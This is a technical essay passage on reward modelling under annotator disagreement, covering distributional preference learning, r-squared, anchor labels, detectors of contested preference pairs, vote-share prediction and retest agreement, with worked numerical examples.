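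To distinguish them, the model needs comparisons with rivals of different quality. Suppose each rival has a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Rival's mean | Response with standard deviation 0.5 wins | Response with standard deviation 1.5 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point lower | 92% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point higher | 8% | 26% |

A response with a wide distribution loses more often to weak responses and wins more often against strong ones. But in a typical preference dataset, a response appears in only one pair, so the model has to combine evidence from similar responses to other prompts. The variance it predicts is therefore a generalisation about similar responses, and may be wrong if the model groups together responses that people judge differently.

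### The categorical model

The categorical version does not assume a normal distribution. It uses n evenly spaced scores, u₁ to uₙ, and assigns each a probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten scores from 0 to 1. If the annotator chose A, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(u_i\mid A)\,p(u_j\mid B)\,h(u_i,u_j)$$

where h is 1 if A's score is higher, 0 if B's is higher, and ½ if they are equal.

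Suppose the possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Response A has a 70% chance of scoring 1 and a 30% chance of scoring 0, while response B always scores 0.5. A then beats B 70% of the time. A's distribution has two peaks, which would suit a response that most people love and the rest dislike. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would peak at 0.7, a score that A never receives.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) criticises both versions for restricting the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution has only one peak, and the spacing of the scores limits the detail of a categorical one. The paper's model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, much as an image generator refines noise into a picture. Repeating the process many times gives a sample of scores that can follow almost any distribution.

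A more flexible output does not add information to the labels. Preference pairs contain no scores, so the diffusion model is trained on invented ones: 0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. If a type of response wins 70% of its comparisons, 70% of its targets are 0.5 and the rest are −0.5. This encourages a distribution with two peaks, even if all the annotators share a mild preference. The training also includes a Bradley-Terry loss, which may change the shape, but that loss uses the same preference labels.

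### Independent draws

Both versions of DPL draw the two scores independently, as if a different annotator had judged each response, when in fact the same annotator judges both. Suppose half of the annotators are generous and would score A at 5 and B at 4, while the other half are strict and would score A at 2 and B at 1. Everyone prefers A. But if the model used the true distribution of scores for each response, it would sometimes compare a strict score for A with a generous score for B, and would predict that A wins only 75% of the time.

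To fit the unanimous choices, DPL has to learn much narrower distributions than the annotators' actual scores would have. Reward variance therefore doesn't estimate how much people's ratings of a response would differ. Differences between annotators that raise or lower both responses' scores equally don't affect the choices, and DPL can only fit the remaining differences as if they affected each response separately. Zhang and colleagues later tested a version that allows the two scores to be correlated during training, using pairs with several annotators.

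Other methods keep the preferences of different groups apart. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats them as separate objectives that may conflict. The aim is a model that cannot be improved for one group without becoming worse for another.

### R-squared

To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r-squared, a standard measure from regression:

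$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\overline{s^2}}$$

The numerator is the variance of the predicted means across responses, and the last term is the average reward variance. An r² of 1 means the prompt and response fully determine the score. The share of variation that comes from hidden context is 1 − r².

For example, suppose two prompts have two responses each. For each prompt, one response has a mean reward of 0 and the other has a mean reward of 1, and each of the four reward distributions has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the means is 0.25 and the average variance of the distributions is also 0.25, so r-squared is 0.5.

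Unlike the raw variances, r-squared does not depend on the scale of the rewards. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so a reward variance of 4 in one model and 1 in another may describe the same data. R-squared stays the same under this multiplication because its numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

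Another problem is that differences between prompts can inflate r-squared. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so training doesn't show the model whether the responses to one prompt are better than the responses to another. If the model in the example added 10 to both means for the second prompt, it would predict the same choices, but the means would be 0, 1, 10 and 11, and r-squared would rise from 0.5 to 0.99. A developer can prevent this by subtracting each prompt's average mean from the means of its responses before calculating r-squared.

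### The synthetic experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on artificial data in which they knew where the hidden context mattered. The options were numbers between 0 and 1, and the hidden variable was a fair coin flip. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number, whatever the coin showed. An option of 0.8 or more had a utility of twice its number on heads and zero on tails, so its average utility still equaled its number.

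The ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts, and so undervalued the options above the 0.8 threshold. An option at 0.79 beats a randomly chosen rival 89% of the time, while one at 0.81 wins only about 46% of the time, despite its slightly higher average utility. DPL correctly assigned high variance to the options above 0.8, whose utility depended on the coin.

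With the true utilities, the variance of the means is 1/12 (0.083) and the average variance from the coin is 0.163, so r-squared is 0.34. The coin affects only a fifth of the options but accounts for about two-thirds of the total variance, so a low r-squared does not mean that hidden context affects most responses.

This was an easy test for DPL. All the options lay on one scale, the coin mattered in one continuous region, and comparisons with options from across the scale could reveal the unusual win rates. The experiment also doesn't show that DPL can recognise differences between people, because the coin could equally stand for two groups of annotators or for one person whose mood changes between comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the high variance could represent either irrationality or unobserved variables.

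### Helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on language data using HH-RLHF, where the criterion for judging a pair is a known source of hidden context. They trained DPL models on the helpfulness labels, on the harmlessness labels, and on the two combined.

| Training labels | R-squared, mean-and-variance model | R-squared, categorical model |
|---|---|---|
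| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of DPL had their lowest r-squared on the combined data. In the mean-and-variance model, the share of variance attributed to hidden context was 11% for helpfulness and 23% for harmlessness, but 47% for the combined data. This is reasonable evidence that a strong conflict between two criteria can lower r-squared even when no labels identify the criteria.

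The absolute r-squared values are much harder to interpret. The mean-and-variance model produced 0.53 on the mixture, while the categorical model produced the same value on harmlessness labels alone. No single threshold could therefore separate data with conflicting criteria from data without them in both models, so comparisons are useful mainly within one version of DPL.

The categorical model's values are probably lower partly because of a bonus that Siththaranjan and colleagues added to stabilise its training. The bonus rewards spreading probability over many scores, which makes the predicted distributions wider. It is 0.23 higher for a response whose distribution covers all ten scores equally than for one whose distribution sits on a single score, a substantial difference compared with the loss of 0.69 for an even guess.

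In the categorical model, r-squared was 0.10 lower for harmlessness than for helpfulness, and another 0.12 lower for the mixture of the two. Something other than mixed instructions therefore caused the first gap, which is nearly as large as the second. A developer who saw only the harmlessness result might wrongly conclude that annotators had received conflicting instructions.

#### Relabelling the data

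The original HH-RLHF labels did not work well for this experiment because models could infer the labelling criterion from the prompt, even though the input did not state it. Most of the helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests, while annotators had written most of the harmlessness prompts to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained on both learned to judge ordinary requests by helpfulness and provocative ones by harmlessness.

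Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. This made the experiment a better test of DPL but less realistic, because the prompts in ordinary datasets often contain clues about the hidden context. For example, if older users mostly ask medical questions and younger users mostly ask about code, a reward model can learn a different average preference for each topic, and some of the disagreement between age groups will not appear as variance.

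The relabelling also complicates the explanation for the lower r-squared. People supplied the helpfulness labels for ordinary requests and the harmlessness labels for provocative prompts, and GPT-3.5 supplied the rest, so the mixture combined two kinds of labeller as well as two criteria. When GPT-3.5 and the original annotators used the same criterion, they agreed only 63% of the time, so some of the fall in r-squared may reflect the change of labeller. Relabelling half of the pairs by their original criterion would show how much.

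Training might have contributed too. The single-criterion models went through their data twice and the combined model only once, so that all of them had about the same number of training steps. A model that sees every pair twice may become more confident in its predictions, which would raise its r-squared.

#### Responses with high variance

Reward variance can also help a developer decide which responses to read. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend examining those with the highest variance. In one example from the combined data, a prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. One response refused and the other wrote the article. DPL gave the article a higher mean reward but also a higher variance, which makes sense if the article was both more helpful and more harmful than the refusal.

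The categorical model gave the higher score to the harmful response on 32.1% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer). Scoring each response at the 1% quantile of its distribution, which penalises variance, reduced that share to 13.4%.

Variance alone does not identify contested pairs, because the predicted split between annotators also depends on the gap between the two responses' means. If two responses each have a standard deviation of 1.5 but their means are 5 points apart, the model predicts that 99% of annotators will make the same choice. With equal means, it predicts an even split, however small the variances are. The developer should also check the predicted choice probability. The variance may be partly a by-product of the score, since Fang and colleagues found that predicted means and spreads remained strongly correlated without extra labels.

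### Random choices and similar responses

R-squared can fall even if all annotators have the same preferences. Suppose the variance of the means is 4 and each annotator judges the quality of a response with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. R-squared is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. If the annotators become tired and the standard deviation of their errors doubles, R-squared falls to 4/(4 + 4), or 0.50. This is a larger fall than the one from harmlessness labels to combined labels in the mean-and-variance model, and it occurs without any lasting disagreement. The definition of hidden context covers such errors, so DPL is meant to include them, but this means its R-squared does not measure how much people differ.

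R-squared also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Suppose the standard deviation of the annotators' errors in the example returns to 1, but the responses become more alike, so the variance of the means drops from 4 to 1. R-squared is again 0.50. A dataset of responses from one strong model could therefore have a lower r-squared than one that mixes strong and weak models, even though the annotators disagree no more about what makes a good answer.

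An ordinary reward model provides a useful baseline. As Fang and colleagues explain, the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding random noise from a standard Gumbel distribution to each score. This noise has a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64, so an ordinary reward model also has an implied r-squared:

$$r^2_{\mathrm{BT}}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\pi^2/6}$$

If a standard Bradley-Terry reward model's scores have a variance of 4 on one dataset and 2 on another, its implied r-squared values are 0.71 and 0.55. Conflicting labels tend to pull the scores together, so its r-squared would probably fall on mixed data too. A lower r-squared from distributional preference learning (DPL) therefore doesn't prove that the predicted variances detected the conflict. DPL's advantage is that it can assign more variance to some responses than to others, and how useful this is depends on whether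 it assigns more to the responses annotators disagree about.

Researchers cannot tell from HH-RLHF whether any of the variance reflects differences between people. *MixDPO* (2026), a study of preference strength, reports that about 115 annotators labeled HH-RLHF, but that the dataset does not include annotator information for individual samples.

Collecting more anonymous labels would not solve this. DPL is an M-estimator, meaning that it chooses a model by minimising an average loss over the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, without annotator information, no M-estimator can reliably estimate how much the margin between two responses varies from person to person, even with unlimited data. The paper also shows that this variance can be estimated if the dataset links pairs of labels from the same person.

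## How well predicted variance finds contested pairs

Even if a predicted variance cannot measure how much people differ, it might help a developer find the pairs on which their votes split. Researchers use the word "variance" for three quantities in reward modelling:

- Reward variance is the spread of scores that one model, such as a DPL model, predicts for one response.
- Ensemble variance is the spread across several reward models that learned the same task from different samples of the data or different random starting points.
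- Between-annotator variance is the spread across models that a developer fits to different people's labels.

Between-annotator variance comes closest to measuring disagreement. In world 1, where every annotator picks the cautious Ramaphosa answer with probability 0.7, the models fitted to each annotator all approach the same margin. In world 2, where 70% of annotators always pick it and the rest never do, the models have large margins in opposite directions. Fitting errors also make the models differ when each annotator has few labels, so the developer should repeat the analysis with the annotators' names shuffled.

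A model learns reward variance from pooled votes, so the variance cannot distinguish between the two cases. At best, it indicates that votes on a pair would split.

Ensemble variance mostly reflects a shortage of data. If each model in an ensemble learns from its own n labels on one choice, and a share p of people prefer the first response, the fitted margin has a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

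With 100 labels, the standard error of the margin is 0.20 when people split evenly and 0.46 when they split 95 to 5, so the margins vary least where people disagree most. The predicted probabilities show the opposite pattern, with a standard error of 5 percentage points for the even split and 2 for the 95 to 5 split. Both standard errors shrink towards zero with more data, even if people remain just as divided.

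### Small margins read as label errors

Early work with ensembles treated a conflict between the models and a label as a sign that the label was wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) measured the strength of each preference by averaging the margins that several reward models gave the recorded choice. It treated pairs with the lowest averages as incorrect or ambiguous, and one of its remedies was to flip labels that the models contradicted.

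Flipping labels can erase a minority preference. Suppose 100 similar pairs have one vote each, with 70 favouring the cautious answer and 30 the short one. With enough data, every model in the ensemble gives the cautious answer a margin of about 0.85, which contradicts those 30 votes. Flipping them would make the vote unanimous, whether they came from careless clicks or from people who prefer short answers.

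Later work kept the idea but used a single reward model. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) recommend dropping pairs with small margins. To check that the margin reflects how reliably a pair would be labelled, they had GPT-4 judge each of 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40% and matched the dataset's label less than half the time. Among the fifth with the largest margins, it was unanimous on more than half and matched the label 83% of the time.

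Twelve answers from GPT-4 measure how consistent one judge is, not how much people disagree. When a judge sees little difference between two responses, its answers will vary, and a person's might too. But annotators can also disagree firmly about two very different responses, and this experiment would not detect that. When Zhang and colleagues tested margins against votes from several people, small margins did not predict which pairs were contested.

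### What choices can reveal about reward variance

A more basic difficulty with the mean-and-variance model is that many different variances fit the same choices. Fang and colleagues describe a rescaling that multiplies every mean and standard deviation by the same constant, which leaves both the choice probabilities and r-squared unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this because it fixes the size of the noise in advance.

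The following derivation is original and goes beyond their result. Annotators compare responses only within a prompt, so each prompt can have its own scaling constant. A developer could double the means and standard deviations for one prompt and halve them for the next without changing any choice probability. Preference data alone therefore cannot show that the responses to one prompt have higher variance than the responses to another.

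R-squared is unreliable here because rescaling the numbers for one prompt can change it without changing the predicted choices. Suppose each of two prompts has two responses with means of −0.5 and 0.5, and the standard deviations are all 0.5 for the first prompt and all 1 for the second. R-squared is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.625), or 0.29. Dividing the second prompt's means and standard deviations by 10 raises R-squared to 0.49, while doing this to the first prompt instead lowers it to 0.20.

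A single prompt raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. With k responses there are k means and k standard deviations. Since the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, one mean can be set to 0 and one standard deviation to 1, which leaves 2k − 2 unknowns. Each pair of responses supplies one probability:

| Responses to the prompt | Unknowns | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
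| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

A developer therefore needs at least four responses, compared in all six pairs, with enough votes to estimate each probability well. Even then, if all four responses have the same mean, every pair splits evenly and the votes contain no information about the standard deviations. At best, the developer learns which of the four responses has the widest distribution, but cannot compare its width with that of a response to another prompt.

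With the usual two responses per prompt, the predicted variances depend on how the network generalises between similar prompts, and one cannot tell from the votes whether it generalises correctly.

### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding labels for individual responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its quality reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. The thresholds are the same for every prompt, so they give all the scores a common zero point and unit. If the response's score follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the chance of passing each threshold is

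$$q_k=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{s}\right),\qquad k=1,2$$

Writing z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, the two equations have one solution:

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so the response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares for another response are 69% and 31%, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so its mean is also 0 but its standard deviation is 2. The model predicts an even split between the two responses, but the anchors show that the second divides people more.

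In a simulation, Fang and colleagues drew the anchor labels from the same distributions as the votes. The two-anchor model recovered the means and standard deviations, and still beat the ordinary mean-and-variance model when they corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

#### Results on four datasets

Fang and colleagues trained on four real datasets (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM), using the votes on each pair as soft labels. PersonalLLM's votes come from ten reward models, so only the other three datasets contain human disagreement. The researchers also discarded every pair whose votes were tied.

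One set of anchors came from a Skywork reward model and two from language models in the DeepSeek-V4 family, so none came from people either. The language models rated each response on six qualities. Responses in the top three quarters of the scores passed the low threshold, and those in the top quarter passed the high one.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models built on a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, in per cent:

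| Training data | Bradley-Terry, majority label | Bradley-Terry, soft label | Mean and variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 58.6 | 44.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.5 | 72.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.8 | 69.1 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM | 68.6 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

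Skywork anchors gave the best accuracy on all four datasets, though they tied for best on PersonalLLM. The gains were much smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. There, the best anchored model beat the best model without anchors by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the two tied on MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

Some of the gain probably comes from the anchor labels rather than from modeling variance. The Skywork model that supplied them itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so the anchored models learned from a stronger model's judgments of quality, while the models without anchors did not. A fairer comparison would also train an ordinary reward model on those labels.

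In the same experiments, just switching from majority labels to soft labels lowered the Bradley-Terry model's log loss on PPE-P from 0.89 to 0.70 when the training data were MultiPref, from 1.00 to 0.88 for HelpSteer3, and from 1.23 to 0.76 for PersonalLLM. It stayed at 0.68 for HelpSteer2. Soft labels thus made the models less overconfident, mainly by shrinking their margins. But a model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.69, and of these models, only the ones trained on HelpSteer2 did better. With 8 billion parameters, the model trained on soft labels from MultiPref reached 0.66, but soft labels raised the HelpSteer2 model's log loss from 0.67 to 0.73.

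These benchmarks have only one label per pair, so they can show that a model is overconfident on average, but not whether it identifies the pairs people disagree on.

#### What a model's anchors say about people

The closed-form solution needs the share of people who would place a response above each threshold. A reward model cannot supply this, because it gives a response the same score every time. Fang and colleagues ran the DeepSeek judges at temperature 0, which makes their answers nearly repeatable. Each response therefore has one fixed anchor result, and its true q₁ and q₂ are each 0 or 1. To predict these results perfectly, a model would need a standard deviation near zero for every response, however much people disagreed about it. Any extra width that comes from the anchors reflects how hard the scorer's result is to predict.

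The human votes still influence the result because training adds the anchor loss to the preference loss with a weight of only 0.1. Any evidence about people has to come from the votes, since the anchors only give the scores a common unit.

The scorer's priorities also matter. The DeepSeek anchors weight instruction-following and factual correctness at 25% each, completeness at 20%, and clarity, conciseness and safety at 10% each. Someone who cares mostly about brevity or safety would place many responses on the other side of a threshold, and a spread around the judge's score isn't designed to represent that person's priorities.

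HelpSteer2 already contains something close to human anchors. The share of its helpfulness ratings above each of two chosen points on the scale could replace the judge's labels. But these shares would also reflect differences in how strictly people rate, which do not affect their choices between responses.

### The test against human votes

Zhang and colleagues tested directly how well reward models distinguish contested pairs from pairs with high agreement. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then tested them on about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For models that give each response a single score, they treated a small margin between the two scores as the sign of a contested pair. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random contested pair above a random high-agreement pair, so 0.5 is chance.

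| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression on ratings, all labels | – | 0.481 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | – |
| Mean and variance, original DPL loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 0.615 | 0.582 |
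| Classifier that predicts ratings | – | 0.648 |

#### Why small margins fail

Part of the failure comes from training on majority labels, which don't record how annotators split. But the Bradley-Terry models trained on every vote did no better, even though their loss rewards smaller margins where votes conflict.

This may be because the model's margins are about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. On MultiPref, the model trained on all votes gave its favoured response an average win probability of 0.66 on contested pairs and 0.67 on agreed pairs. The average was 0.69 on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. It was 0.58 on pairs that most annotators called a tie, so a small margin picks out responses that people find equally good. Contested pairs often contain responses that differ clearly, for instance in length, and a reward model that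 has learned the average taste for length will give them a large margin.

An AUROC below 0.5 also means the opposite rule would have worked better. Treating large margins as a sign of a contested pair gives an AUROC of 0.60 for Nemotron on MultiPref, close to the 0.615 from the new mean-and-variance model. For the Bradley-Terry model trained on all votes, it gives 0.562, slightly above the original DPL loss. Choosing the direction after seeing the test results gives this rule an unfair advantage over the other detectors, and the rule barely beats chance on HelpSteer2. It would still be a sensible extra baseline for any variance-based method.

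#### The changes to the loss

The original DPL loss uses only which response an annotator chose, while the new one also uses how strongly annotators preferred it. The new loss treats a score difference below 0.5 in either direction as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and one of 1.5 or more as a significant preference. Training then matches the predicted probability of each rating to the share of annotators who gave it.

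These fixed boundaries give the scores a unit, as anchors do, so multiplying all the scores by a constant now changes the predictions. They also distinguish pairs that would get the same result in a plain vote. Suppose two responses have equal mean scores. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will significantly prefer either response. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that only 13% will call a tie and 31% will significantly prefer each response. The boundaries work only to the extent that annotators mean the same thing by "significantly".

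Zhang and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the two scores vary independently. During training, they gave them a correlation ρ, equal to the share of annotators who called a tie times a constant between 0 and 1. The variance of the difference is then

$$s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\,s_As_B$$

If both standard deviations are 1, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 1.41 to 1. Annotators can then be generous or strict towards both responses without making the predicted choice more random.

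The detector itself does not rely on variance alone. It ranks pairs by

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(s_A+s_B)$$

and treats low values as contested, with λ chosen on a separate set of 500 pairs. The AUROC for this score therefore does not isolate the contribution of the predicted spreads.

The classifier uses the individual helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. It predicts the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and the detector multiplies the predicted shares for 1 and 5. A response that half of the annotators rate 1 and half rate 5 gets the highest possible value, 0.25, while one that everybody rates 3 gets 0. This was the best detector in the test, and having direct evidence about each response probably helped.

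#### How firm the comparison is

The test sets contained 178 contested pairs for MultiPref and 147 for HelpSteer2, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The difference between 0.573 and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 is therefore no evidence that the new mean-and-variance loss finds contested pairs better than the old one. The evidence from MultiPref is stronger, but it still comes from only one test set.

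The original loss may also have been a weak baseline because its training went badly. The model trained with it matched annotators' choices only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66% and 68% for the model trained with the new loss. A model that barely predicts which response people prefer is unlikely to show how well the original loss could find contested pairs.

### What an AUROC of 0.65 is worth

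Suppose a developer has a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 and 10,000 pairs, 24% of which are contested, as in HelpSteer2. If the detector's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for contested and uncontested pairs, the 1,000 highest-ranked pairs would include about 440 contested ones, compared with about 240 in a random 1,000. More than four-fifths of the contested pairs would still fall outside the top 1,000.

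To catch 80% of the contested pairs, the developer would have to flag about 6,600 pairs, and 71% of those would be false alarms. A detector this weak can help decide which pairs to send to more annotators, but deleting every pair it flags would mostly remove pairs that annotators agree on.

Zhang and colleagues tried their classifier on WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts in which a language model judges the answers. They averaged the classifier's scores over answers from five leading models and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and eight were underspecified. This suggests that the ranking finds recognisable kinds of dispute, but without a matching sample of low-ranked prompts, we can't tell how much better than chance it is.

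### Language models as judges of contested pairs

A language model that compares two responses can declare a tie, so its ties might seem a cheap way to find disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, another benchmark. The table shows how often the judge named a winner:

| Annotators' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
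| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge showed the same pattern as the reward models. It named a winner less often when people saw no difference between the responses, but no less often when they strongly disagreed than when they agreed.

On contested MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a provocative request and the other refused, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. When both responses refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, and those that simply said they were unable to comply won 22%. For underspecified prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked what the user meant. A developer who uses such a judge to settle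 contested pairs therefore adopts the judge's preferences on refusals and clarifying questions.

### Predicting the vote share directly

A developer who wants to know how people would split can train a model to predict the share of votes directly instead of deriving it from a variance. A Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote already does this in principle, but it performed poorly in the test above, so any improvement has to come from a better model or better training.

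In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to predict how people's preferences split, using a small reward model. Three annotators guessed how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs, so the model was tested against estimates of other people's preferences rather than actual votes. Its predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several. The researchers then asked a Llama 3 model for ten simulated votes on each training pair, and changed the loss to require a larger margin when those votes were unanimous. The correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose to 0.63, and the average error fell from 26 to 23 percentage points.

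Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained "autoraters", language models that judge responses, to state the percentage of people who would prefer one of them. One method teaches the model to reproduce vote shares from ten labels per pair. The other uses reinforcement learning and needs only one label per pair. If the model states a probability p and the label y is 1 or 0, it receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)². When a share q of people would give the label 1, the expected reward is

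$$1-(p-q)^2-q(1-q)$$

This is highest when p = q, so the model can learn the share from one vote per pair if it sees many similar pairs.

With the same budget of 50,000 labels, reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each beat imitation on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. For Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error in the predicted share was 0.076 with reinforcement learning and 0.097 with imitation. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence gave 0.084. The gain over rescaling was larger for Qwen-2.5-7B, where reinforcement learning reduced the error from 0.117 to 0.089. The comparison changes both the training method and the number of pairs, so it does not prove that developers should always prefer single labels.

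An error of 0.076 is still large. Its square root is 0.28, so a typical prediction was off by about 28 percentage points. Each reference share came from only ten votes, but the resulting sampling error accounts for at most 0.025 of the 0.076.

Those votes also came from a language model. Li and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash judge each pair while playing randomly chosen personas, because few datasets have enough human votes per pair. The only human judgments came from PandaLM, a test set with three annotators per pair. On that set, the Gemma autorater matched the majority label 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This does not show that the autorater can predict how many people disagree with the majority.

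*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) also learns from vote shares, but it uses an ensemble of reward functions, trained together so that the proportion favouring a response matches the proportion of annotators who chose it. Unlike ordinary ensemble variance, the spread across this ensemble is designed to represent split votes. Matching the votes does not show that the reward functions correspond to real groups of annotators. If every annotator chose the cautious answer with probability 0.7, 70% of the functions in a matching ensemble would still always favour it and 30% never would.

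Checking predicted vote shares against human labels is harder for a single pair than for a whole dataset. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a pair's vote share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 81 to 97 labels when the share is between 30% and 70%. Estimating the average error over many pairs takes only two labels per pair. If p is the predicted share, q is the true share, and y₁ and y₂ are labels from two randomly chosen people, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has an expected value of (p − q)². Averaging it over many pairs therefore estimates the mean squared error of the predictions. MultiPref has four annotators on each of its 10,000 pairs, which is enough for this.

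## Asking the same annotator twice

A developer can test whether annotators would repeat their choices by showing them the same pair again. Even a developer who could predict the vote on the two Ramaphosa answers exactly would not know whether the three annotators who chose the short one would choose it again.

Retest agreement is how often an annotator gives the same answer when shown the same item twice. A rate of 80% means little until it is compared with the rate at which different annotators agree. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement.

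### From agreement rates to variance

Suppose annotator i picks response A with probability p_i every time she sees the pair. Across all annotators, these probabilities have mean m and variance v. The variance is zero if everyone has the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities differ more.

Two randomly chosen people agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens with probability

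$$m^2+(1-m)^2 = 1-2m(1-m)$$

One annotator matches her own earlier answer with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)², or 1 − 2p_i + 2p_i². The average of p_i² across annotators is m² + v, so average retest agreement is

$$1-2m+2(m^2+v) = 1-2m(1-m)+2v$$

This exceeds the agreement between different people by 2v, so v is half the gap.

With m = 0.7, different people agree 58% of the time. If retest agreement is 80%, v is (0.80 − 0.58)/2 = 0.11. A single vote, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Lasting differences between people account for 0.11/0.21, or about 52%, of that variance, and the other 48% is variation within each person.

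| Retest agreement when m = 0.7 | v | Share of variance from lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.06 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 52% |
| 90% | 0.16 | 76% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 100% |

The top row is the world in which everyone leans the same way, and the bottom row is the world of two firm camps.

Very different populations can have the same v. With v = 0.11, 70% of people might pick the cautious answer 92% of the time while the rest pick it 19% of the time. Or 52% of people might always give the same answer, with 70% of them choosing the cautious one, while everyone else picks it with probability 0.7 each time they are asked. Telling these populations apart takes at least three answers per person.

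The estimate also needs a fair number of annotators. If 100 annotators judge one pair twice, the standard error of v is about 0.02. To estimate the average v for a whole dataset, a developer can average both agreement rates over many pairs, using the same pairs for both. Otherwise, the gap between the rates may only reflect that one set of pairs was easier.

### Memory, mood and changes of mind

The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent apart from her stable leaning. When annotators remember their first answers, this assumption fails and the formula overestimates lasting disagreement. Suppose annotators don't differ from one another, but 30% remember their first answer and repeat it. Retest agreement rises from 58% to 71%, and the formula wrongly attributes 30% of the variance to lasting differences between annotators. A mood that lasts for a whole session has a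 similar effect if both answers come from that session.

Changes of mind bias the estimate the other way. Suppose everyone holds a firm view in both sessions, but between them 5% of people switch from the cautious answer to the short one and another 5% switch in the opposite direction. Retest agreement falls to 90%, and the formula wrongly treats 24% of the variance as passing variation.

The order of the responses also affects how consistent an annotator looks. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, and perfectly inconsistent if the developer reverses it. If the developer randomises the order, that annotator will pick the same response half the time, as if choosing at random.

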